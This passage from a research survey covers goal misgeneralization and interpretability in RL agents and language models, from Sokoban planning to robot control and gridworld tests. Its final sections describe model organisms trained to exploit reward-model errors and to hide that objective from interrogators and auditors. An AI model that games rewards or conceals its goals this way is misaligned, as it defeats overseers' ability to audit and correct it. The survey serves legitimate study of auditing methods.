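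In an invented example, a box stands on square 1 of a straight corridor with a target on square 6. The box needs a "right" arrow on each of squares 1 to 5 to reach the target. The first step puts arrows on squares 1 and 5, one extension adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3, completing the route. If square 3 were a wall, negative activation would spread outwards from it and erase both halves of the route.

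To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, which reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. They also made the negative activations at dead ends positive. Backtracking then failed in 85 percent of cases when they changed the long-term channels and 49 percent when they changed the short-term ones. The short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, which may explain the lower figure. Four networks trained from other seeds had the same kinds of channels and kernels, so these findings have been replicated more than most of the maze findings.

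Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through probes, raising the success rate for the agent's own movement from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. The researchers attribute this to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A failure to steer with a probe's vector is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the representation. The account of subgoals is still incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

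Because much is already known about how the Sokoban agent plans, it can now be used to test interpretability methods, including automated ones. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI research agents the trained network and asked whether it plans. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings, and the team recovered 8.33 of them on average. It did best on the probing results and missed the bidirectional search. The models may have seen the paper in training, although other set-ups using some of the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings. Those set-ups often chose unsuitable concepts to probe at the start, which hindered all their later work.

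### A planner with only one goal

Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as an existing mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. In their view, the strength of a path's activation serves as its value. This value differs from the reward, which penalizes every step, because the activations do not encode path length. The network normally picks the shorter path only because that path connects first.

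They showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its memory, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, but when the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

Whether this counts as mesa-optimization depends on how strictly the term is defined. The network does more than react reflexively, since it builds alternatives, discards those that fail and keeps the strongest. But these alternatives compete square by square, while the team's own 2024 definition of search requires evaluating whole or partial plans by their predicted outcomes. The mismatch with the reward is also harmless in ordinary play, and it concerns the choice of route, since the agent still aims to put the boxes on the targets.

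Every Sokoban level has the same objective, so variation in the agent's activations reflects different routes to it. This makes Sokoban good for studying plans but poorly suited to studying a wrong goal. Nothing else on the board competes with the targets as a place to put boxes, so no standard level is a distinguishing level and there is no second goal to install. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the objective enters largely through fixed kernels that start routes at targets. A researcher could try to make those kernels respond to another object, but would first have to add one to the game and decide what it should mean. Adding a second kind of target that usually sits beside the first during training would create a proxy, but the researcher would have to retrain the agent and repeat much of the analysis.

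### Many goals in Craftax

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and earns reward for a long series of achievements. Many achievements have prerequisites. To make a pickaxe, for example, the agent needs a crafting table, which requires wood. In 2025, a researcher in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program chose the game because these chains might encourage an agent to represent subgoals and use the same set of skills to pursue each in turn. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that read a buffer of past observations and was trained with PPO for a billion steps.

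The researcher first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were equivalent probes trained on the raw observation. An agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it will do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

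The researcher next turned to the weights, retraining copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each on a single new reward, such as killing cows, collecting coal or placing stone on water, with a strong penalty on changing the weights. The researcher then moved only the most-changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original perform as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

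The sets of weights were not arbitrary. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, as expected for similar tasks. Retraining on one reward with five different seeds changed many of the same weights, whereas sets chosen at random would have had almost no overlap. The original agent usually pursued two goals when given the weights for both at once.

The researcher interprets these weights as controlling reflexes tied to particular goals. On this reading, retraining on coal strengthens immediate responses to coal, and there is no general planner that takes "coal" as its target. The researcher calls the evidence inconclusive, since the weights might instead evaluate actions against a goal. Either way, each set of weights serves one goal, and the method offers no obvious way to give the agent an arbitrary new goal.

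The transplant also isn't retargeting in the strict sense, because it required retraining a copy on the new goal first. It also doesn't show where the original agent's goals were. The penalty pushed retraining towards small changes, and a network of this size may have many small sets of weights that could redirect it. Retraining only a random 5,000 weights for each reward would help check this. If that worked equally well, the location of the most-changed weights would be weak evidence of where the goals were.

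### What a probe has to beat

In both games, probes predicted what the agent would do next. Only in Sokoban did this say something about the agent's internals, and the difference lies in the baseline. Let $x$ be the observation, $h$ the network's activations and $g$ the subgoal that the probe should predict. Let $S$ be the score of a given kind of probe on new data. The useful quantity is the gain over the input:

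$$\Delta = S(h \to g) - S(x \to g).$$

If a network has no memory, $h$ is computed from $x$ alone, so it cannot contain any information about $g$ that $x$ lacks. A positive $\Delta$ then means that the network has partly computed $g$ from the observation, in a form that a simple probe can decode. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the probe may only be decoding a copy of the observation. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of an internal goal only if it is higher than that of the same probe trained on the input.

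For an agent with memory, $h$ can also hold information from earlier observations, which gives the activations an advantage over a baseline that sees only the current observation. The Craftax probes had this advantage and still did no better than the baseline. But this doesn't prove that the agent has no internal subgoals. When the input already reveals the answer, a probe can produce $\Delta \approx 0$ whether or not the network has subgoals. Probes in simulated robot mazes can have the same limitation.

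The comparison is fair only if the baseline has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Bush and colleagues' smallest baseline used only the contents of a single square, which are little help in predicting where a box will go. They also tried patches of up to seven by seven squares, which makes the comparison stricter. The probe must also be too simple to do the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that predicts all the steps of a plan at once, because a decoder that predicted them one by one could use its early guesses to fill in the rest. Even if a probe passes, it has to be followed by an intervention.

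The test can be passed in an environment where a simple probe cannot read the answer from the current observation. Sokoban meets this condition because working out a box's route takes many steps of computation. For goals, the more direct way to meet it is to let the same observation occur under different goals. Suppose a sign at the entrance tells a delivery cart whether to go to the lift or the charging station, and both routes begin with the same long corridor. Halfway along the corridor, a probe on the current view can do no better than chance, while a probe on the activations could be right every time. That would show that the cart retains the sign's instruction. If swapping the activations then sent the cart to the other destination, in buildings with different layouts, that would show that the activations encode where it is heading.

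A misgeneralized goal is harder to test in this way because it doesn't change between episodes. If a cart always heads for the lift, a probe has no other goal to distinguish from that one. The researcher would have to compare agents with different goals, preferably copies of one trained network, as in Craftax, so that their activations remain comparable. Each goal would need several copies, with some held back for testing, because otherwise the probe could learn to recognize individual copies instead of their goals.

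## Continuous-control tasks

Researchers have to judge a simulated robot's goal from whole movements. The robot outputs several real numbers at every step, such as the torque (twisting force) at each joint, and a slightly stronger push at one knee reveals nothing about a destination. In a maze, by contrast, one move at a junction can show which way an agent is heading. The reward in continuous-control tasks is usually dense, meaning the agent receives it at every step, and the most popular benchmarks have a single task with no object to pursue.

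### Why "run forward" leaves little room for a second goal

Ignore HalfCheetah's penalty for effort, so that the runner earns only its forward speed, and let $x_t$ be its position after $t$ steps of length $\Delta t$. The total reward over $T$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{x_t - x_{t-1}}{\Delta t} = \frac{x_T - x_0}{\Delta t}.$$

In an episode of fixed length, "run as fast as possible" and "get as far as possible" are therefore the same goal, and no level can separate them. Other candidate goals are little better. The track is flat and empty and the runner can't turn, so "move right" means the same as "move forward". The policy's 17 inputs don't include the runner's position along the track, so a policy without memory can't head for a particular place.

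A researcher could still change the floor or the body. On ice, the runner might keep cycling its legs without moving forward, as if leg movement were its goal. But an agent that was trying to move forward and slipping would look the same.

Tasks with a movable target make it possible to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a given point. If that point were always on the left during training, "go to the target" and "swing left" would earn nearly the same reward. Putting the target on the right would then make the two goals require different movements. AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a given place, allows the same test with a walking robot.

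### How simple a successful controller can be

Surprisingly simple policies can also do well on standard locomotion tasks. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) trained policies that only multiply the normalized state by a table of weights, which for HalfCheetah has 6 × 17 = 102 entries. The algorithm tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that increased the reward. After 10 million steps it scored 5,024 on HalfCheetah, against about 11,500 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep-learning algorithm. It scored higher than SAC on two other tasks, Hopper and Walker2D.

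Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the state from the policy altogether. Each joint $i$ follows a wave fixed in advance,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ advances at one speed in the first half of the cycle and another in the second. A low-level controller still uses joint readings to keep the limbs on these paths, but nothing the robot senses can change the paths. The table gives average scores after one million training steps, with the random-search policies in the "linear" column.

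| Task | Fixed waves | Linear | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2D | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

SAC outperforms the waves on four of the tasks, which suggests that its policies do something the waves can't. But a robot can run moderately well with no representation of where it is or where it is going, so competent running is poor evidence of a goal. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, the waves are clearly a device.

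So little suffices partly because episodes start from a very narrow range of poses. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) points out that policies trained this way become tied to a particular trajectory. Benjamin Recht, who helped produce the random-search results, concluded in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

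An agent can behave unusually on these tasks without having an unusual goal. Mania and colleagues found that different seeds produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, all of which are ways of earning the same reward. Some policies also learned to stand still, because the humanoid earns 5 points per step for not falling, or 5,000 over a full episode. That bonus is a flaw in the reward, and the researchers removed it during training.

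### Phases of a gait

In an interpretability study, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) asked whether a trained HalfCheetah policy divides running into phases, much as biologists divide walking into stance and swing. They recorded 5,000 steps, compressed each state into two dimensions and grouped nearby states. They used ten groups because that number made the next group most predictable from the current one. The runner passed through these phases in a roughly repeating order, with some branches. To show which of the 17 state variables influenced the torques in each phase, they fitted a simpler model for each phase that adds up a separate contribution from each variable.

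The method did not find consistent phases in Ant or Walker2D. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, grouped steps by the action, next state and next action as well as the current state. Its measure of regularity is close to 1 if the robot leaves each phase immediately and always enters the same one next. This measure rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant and from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D, which usually stays in the same phase from one step to the next. Part of the improvement comes from the method's design, because the next step now helps define the current phase and the method uses the same measure to choose the number of phases.

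Both papers describe the phases as something the policy has learned internally, but the researchers clustered recorded states and actions, not the network's activations. A robot driven by fixed periodic signals would presumably show phases too. The results describe a motor pattern, which could be the same whether a runner is heading for a flag or just running.

### Steering a robot's speed and height

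Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They have many possible targets, but the best-known steering experiment changed how a robot moves rather than what it tries to do (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). Each neuron in certain layers of these models adds a fixed vector to the network's running total. The researchers found the words that each vector makes more likely, picked out groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow", and held those neurons at a chosen value while the robot acted.

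The experiments tested OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the ten simulated household tasks of LIBERO-Long, with ten runs per task in each setting. Activating the "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 27.73 percent further on average than activating the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54 percent further in some settings. Standardized effect sizes ranged from −0.091, almost no effect, to 1.419, a large one. Activating neurons associated with "up" moved the hand much more when the neurons were in the later layers than when they were in the early ones.

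On a physical robot arm, the researchers used the 3-billion-parameter π0-FAST, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations that varied in speed or height but weren't labeled for either. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements in a task with a toy seal. Steering the "high", "fast" or random neurons had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction worked less well than steering. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered action, which the researchers compared with the steered network's output. The test therefore shows that steering changed the output, but not that the arm completed the task more slowly.

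Unlike the phase studies, these experiments intervene on activations, and they show that the model uses some of its language concepts to control movement. But the task was still to put the penguin in the basket. Evidence about goals would require an edit that made the arm fetch a different toy, wherever the toys were.

### Robot arms and red distractors

An older study of robot arms comes closer to testing for a wrong goal. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to use camera images to move two simulated arms, Fetch and Jaco, to a randomly placed red sphere. Each action dimension had only five settings, so the agents had a coarse approximation of continuous control. Some agents trained with fixed visuals, while others trained with constantly changing colours and textures on everything except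 the target. Some agents also had joint sensors.

The researchers then added a second object that had never appeared in training. The table shows how often the Jaco arm reached the target.

| Training of the Jaco arm | No distractor | Yellow sphere | Blue sphere | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed visuals, camera only | 99.5% | 28.1% | 72.0% | 27.4% |
| Fixed visuals, camera and joint sensors | 99.5% | 45.1% | 91.4% | 25.8% |
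| Randomized visuals, camera only | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Randomized visuals, camera and joint sensors | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.0% |

Of the two other colours, only yellow also registers in the red channel, so Dai and colleagues concluded that agents trained with fixed visuals mainly detect large red areas. Some maze agents similarly seemed to rely on a single colour channel. Randomized visuals probably helped because red surfaces sometimes appeared elsewhere during training, so redness alone was an unreliable guide.

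"Reach for something red" would be a proxy goal, and a level with the red cube would distinguish it from the goal of reaching the target. But the researchers recorded only whether the arm reached the target within 20 steps. An arm that went straight to the cube and one that hovered between the two objects would both count as failures, although only the first would be goal misgeneralization.

Saliency maps did not establish what the agents were doing. With fixed visuals, the red cube was bright on the camera-only Jaco agent's map but barely visible on the map for the agent with joint sensors. Yet the cube reduced both agents' success by more than 70 percentage points. The mapping method also introduced errors. When it blurred part of the image, some agents seemed to mistake the blurred patch for the target, so the researchers covered patches with an average image instead.

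### When the learned reward is wrong

In some robot tasks, a wrong goal is easy to identify, but it is in the reward rather than in the agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict which of two robot movements was better, using 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. They then trained policies on this learned reward and, for comparison, on the true one.

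| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the example movements approached the mouth from the front. Let $y$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The true reward rises as $|y|$ falls, but the learned reward rose as $y$ fell. Moving the spoon from 10 cm in front of the mouth to the mouth increases both rewards. If the spoon continues to 10 cm behind, $|y|$ returns to 10 while $y$ falls to −10, so the learned reward was highest when the spoon moved behind the person's head. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun.

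The policies successfully pursued the reward they were given, which rated them above policies that did the task, so this is a case of a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion, in which a learned reward depends on something that only correlates with the true cause. An agent training on the true feeding reward can learn that overshooting is bad by doing it, whereas the reward network had few examples from behind the head. High accuracy on familiar movements did not reveal the problem in either network's goal, but training would have corrected it only in the policy.

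### Why every probe succeeds in AntMaze

AntMaze has explicit destinations, but a September 2026 result shows that a probe can easily seem to find a representation of them. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from recorded movements and receive the goal as an input. Many methods try to encode goals by how long they take to reach. Researchers can check such an encoding by training a probe to predict the travel distance $d(s,g)$ from the agent's state $s$ to the goal $g$.

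In a large maze, a multilayer probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on the goal's two raw coordinates, on a fixed random projection of the goal, and on a learned representation. The maze makes this inevitable for any sufficiently flexible probe. Its walls never move, so a goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else. If a representation $\varphi$ gives every goal a different code, the distance is always some function of the code:

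$$d(s,g) = F(s, \varphi(g)), \qquad F(s,z) = d(s, \varphi^{-1}(z)).$$

The probe can learn $F$, in effect the map of the maze, even if the code contains nothing about distance beyond the goal's identity. Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw input, as in Craftax, exposes this problem. Testing the probe in mazes it was not trained on would avoid it, because coordinates alone would no longer determine the distance.

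Sakib and colleagues instead used a decoder with nothing to train. Their exact representation lists the goal's distance from each of 256 landmarks. For each landmark $k$, they added the agent's distance from it, $m_k$, to that landmark's entry in the goal's code, $c_k$. The smallest sum was their estimate:

$$\text{estimated distance} = \min_k\,(m_k + c_k).$$

A route through a landmark can't be shorter than the shortest route, and the two are equally long if the landmark lies on the shortest route. The estimate is therefore accurate for a code that contains distances. For a table of random numbers, the estimate's rank correlation with the true distances was 0.004.

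Agents nevertheless did about as well with the random table. With one training algorithm, they reached the goal 31.9 percent of the time with random codes, 30.0 percent with exact distances and 32.2 percent with the learned representation. Attaching a random code to the agent's own position instead of the goal's raised success by about 40 percentage points. These agents seem to have needed inputs that identified their goal and distinguished the places they passed through, but not distances encoded in the goal.

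The researchers trained new agents for each kind of code, so the comparison shows what an agent doesn't need, but not what any one trained network ignores. The result also depends on the network's design. When the network could attend to each landmark separately, exact distances raised success to 63.2 percent, while the learned representation reached only 36.1 percent.

### A task that would test for a wrong goal

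There is very little direct evidence of goal misgeneralization in continuous control. The clearest case is an agent, described by Shah and colleagues, that kept following a bad guide. Its world has simulated physics and continuous first-person control, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), but the evidence that it learned the wrong goal comes only from its behaviour. None of the locomotion, robot-arm or AntMaze studies above shows a robot that was trained with a correct reward competently pursuing a different goal, and none locates such a goal in a network.

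The easiest next step would be to repeat the red-cube test and record which object the arm touches first. A more informative task would put the four-legged Ant in a walled room with a ball and a blue mat, and reward it only for touching the ball. In nearly all training levels the ball lies on the mat, so an ant that heads for the mat collects the same reward. In test levels the two are far apart, and the walls vary enough that neither object is always in the same direction.

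For each test level, researchers would record whether the ant reached the ball first, the mat first or neither, and how long it took. An ant that went to the mat as quickly as it used to reach the ball would show goal misgeneralization, while one that fell over or wandered would show a capability failure. To check whether the test rooms are too hard, researchers would train a second group of ants with the ball and mat always placed independently. They could then vary the share of training levels with the ball off the mat, as in the gridworld experiments. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects in their mazes, which would be reasonable here too. If each run took about as long as one of Sakib and colleagues' experiments (two to twelve hours on one graphics processor), 20 seeds would take at most ten days.

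Researchers could then look for the goal inside the network by swapping activations between two runs, one with the mat on the left and one with it on the right. A walking robot's activations presumably change throughout each stride, so the swap would have to be between moments in the same phase of the gait, which the phase-finding methods could help identify. As in the cheese maze, a swap that redirected the ant might change only its representation of the mat's location, not its goal. A stricter test would be whether a single edit sends the ant to the ball instead of the mat in many different rooms.

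## Language-model agents in gridworlds and with trained-in objectives

Most agents described so far have at most a few million weights and learned everything they do from reward in one simulated world. A language-model agent has billions of weights, learned most of its skills from text and usually receives its goal as an instruction. Some researchers have put such a model in a gridworld, where they can still compute the best move at every step. Others have trained a language model to have an objective they chose, so that they already know the objective when they look for it in the model.

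### GPT-OSS-20B on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They wrote each Minigrid board as text, with exactly one token (the unit in which a language model reads text) per square, and told the model to reach the goal square one move at a time. Because the model was given the whole board, a standard search algorithm could compute the optimal moves.

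The boards ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and wall density ranged from 0, an open room, to 1, a maze without loops. Each combination of size and density had ten boards with ten runs per board, for a total of 3,000 runs. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest boards to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent in open rooms to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes.

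The researchers mirrored, rotated or transposed the boards, or swapped the start and the goal, to check whether anything besides difficulty mattered. These changes preserve the size, wall density and shortest-path length, and none made a significant difference. A CoinRun agent would fail this test, because a mirrored level has its coin on the left. The test is weaker on random boards, where the goal can lie in any direction. A model that favoured moving right would do better on some boards after mirroring and worse on others, so the differences could cancel out.

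### The useless key

The researchers then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Only about 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, and three-quarters of those went towards the key. On another board, two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same board without a key.

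The 17 percent is better evidence of attraction to the key than the 67.3 percent, because it came with wasted moves towards the key. Taking the key required no extra moves in the level that produced the 67.3 percent, so it is not a distinguishing level. An indifferent model would choose that path about half the time, and a model might prefer it for another reason, such as the direction of the first move. The 67.3 percent needs to be compared with how often the model took the same path when no key lay on it.

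The agent in the keys-and-chests game also collected keys it could not use, but it had learned to do so from reward in levels where keys were scarce. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training text, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, so the model may have fetched the key as a precaution, assuming that an object in the instructions must matter. Replacing the key with an object that has no such associations, while keeping the instructions the same length, would help separate the two explanations.

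### A goal in the prompt

Training adjusted the maze agent's weights until it reliably reached the cheese, without any description of the cheese, and whatever goal resulted is the same in every episode. GPT-OSS-20B instead gets its goal from each prompt, and its weights stay fixed. If it pursues something else, it may have misread the instruction, or a habit from its earlier training may have overridden the instruction. To call this goal misgeneralization, we would need to know what that earlier training rewarded, and the researchers did not train the model on these boards.

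An advantage of prompts is that researchers can change the goal without changing the board, for example by naming either a red exit or a blue one. But Arghal and colleagues' main experiments used a single goal square marked with a letter. A probe that locates "the goal" on such a board may only be locating the letter, just as channel 55 in the maze agent locates the cheese.

### Before and after reasoning

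GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it gives a move. The researchers recorded its activations at the last three tokens before this reasoning and at the last three before the answer. They trained probes to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network probe classified about 70 percent of squares correctly, and did best on 11 by 11 boards, at 75.7 percent. A linear probe classified only 39.1 percent correctly on those boards, so the model does not store the map in a simple linear form.

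The decoded map was blurred. The probe found most goal and agent squares but also gave their neighbours the same labels, and it was poor at finding walls. Even on the largest boards, its best guess for the goal or the agent averaged less than two steps from the right square.

After the reasoning, the map's accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 percent, while the next move became easier to decode. A decoder that predicted ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. Activations from before the reasoning were more useful for predicting sequences of five or more moves, but the decoder still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1 percent, but repeating one direction would also beat that, because routes often run straight for several squares.

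Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next action. The longer plan may also have moved into the written reasoning, which the model can reread. A Sokoban agent produces no written reasoning, so its plan has to be in its activations.

The researchers used the map probe to check whether the model's bad moves would have been optimal on the map decoded from its activations, which behaviour alone cannot show. On average, 57.9 percent would have been, which suggests that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the board rather than a lapse in pursuing the goal. However, at least one of the four moves is optimal on any map that has a path to the goal, so perhaps a quarter or more of the bad moves would be optimal even on an unrelated map. In the densest mazes, the figure was only 37.4 percent. The real board also predicted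 the model's moves better than the decoded map did, averaging 86.9 percent versus 82.5 percent across board sizes.

### Patching every layer

To test whether the model uses what the probes decoded, the researchers copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. They describe these experiments as preliminary. Copying one layer's activations at the tokens the probes had read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers copied all layers at once, either at the tokens that spell out the board or at the token just before the answer.

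We learn little from either successful edit about where the model represents its goal. Copying every layer's activations at the board's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model another board, and copying them just before the answer is nearly the same as pasting in the other run's answer. In the maze agent, by contrast, changing one activation in one layer often redirected the mouse. A convolutional network's structure largely determines where it stores an object's position, whereas a language model can store copies at many tokens and in many layers, so overwriting one copy may have no effect.

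### Frontier models and hidden boards

Arghal and colleagues used fully visible boards because language models did badly when squares they had not yet seen were hidden. On the partly hidden boards, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and moved towards known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. Its reasoning focused on the current position and neglected earlier moves.

This is no longer a fair description of the frontier. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid with no stated rules or goal, scored by comparing the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score of a frontier model at 0.51 percent in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July. The test set-up partly explains the low scores. GPT-5.6 improved once it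 could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when it kept its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with its reasoning kept, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

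Those models' weights are not public, so outside researchers can't probe them. But Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open-weight model to run on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Researchers could now try the goal study on partly hidden boards with a model they can inspect. Frieder's agents also save the rules they have confirmed to files, so researchers looking for such an agent's goal would have to examine its notes as well as its activations.

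### A model with a known objective

In the gridworld, researchers know which goal they gave the model but not which goal it has. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that began instead with an objective the researchers had trained into the model.

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that imitates how human judges score answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The trained model also exploited the other five.

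The five held-out errors test whether the model learned more than 47 separate habits. If it had learned only those habits, it should not make the held-out errors, because all that connects the behaviours is the information that reward models score them highly. The model might still have learned to do everything the documents listed, without any regard for reward, so the researchers also tested it on errors that they introduced only at test time. They conclude that it has a general tendency to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly.

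The researchers deliberately trained the model towards the objective, so this is not a case of goal misgeneralization. The trained model is a useful model organism for testing detection methods, but it provides no evidence about how often such objectives arise by accident.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal its reasons, then gave it to four teams who knew only that something was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data identified the reward-model errors as the cause, and the key step for them was finding the small set of documents that described the errors. The fourth team, which did not have the data, failed. Real training data may contain no such documents, and four teams are too few to rank the methods they used.

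The quickest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same sentence worked just as well, although the autoencoder had seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

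This comparison resembles the one with raw observations that undermined the Craftax probes, but here the internal method also passed a harder test. When the query was a recipe to which the model had added chocolate, the search returned only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they partly caused the model to add chocolate.

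### An open copy

Claude's weights are private, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained the copy on the same documents, then on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the errors than the other. This made it exploit both the trained and the held-out errors more. Training it to imitate the high-scoring answers generalized less well to the held-out errors, so the training method can determine whether the model learns an objective or a collection of habits.

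In the last stage, an automated interrogator tried to make the model confess its objective, and training rewarded the model for concealing it. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the objective. Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation, which had sometimes revealed the original model's objective, also stopped working. So for an agent that can talk, a question can't serve as the equivalent of a distinguishing level.

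Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the 20 features with the highest total activation at the start of the model's answers. One of them was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The same feature responded to the documents about reward models. The sparse autoencoder had been trained only on the original Llama model, without this additional training, which is encouraging for its use on models with unknown objectives.

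But the evidence is correlational, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, but also to other subjects, including machine learning. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily have overlooked it, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

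### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model organism can also be too easy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained to believe false facts, six to give bad advice, six to keep a word secret, and one to like cats. Most of these "objectives" are subjects or secrets, not outcomes that a model acts to bring about.

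The method needs no knowledge of the training data:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference for each of the first five tokens. Call the result $\bar\delta$.
3. Translate $\bar\delta$ into the words it is most closely associated with.
4. Add a multiple of $\bar\delta$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read what it writes.

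For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, and the steered answers turned into recipes. Minder and colleagues then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained on, either with these results or only by chatting with the models. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the broad subject.

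| Evidence given to the agent | Further questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
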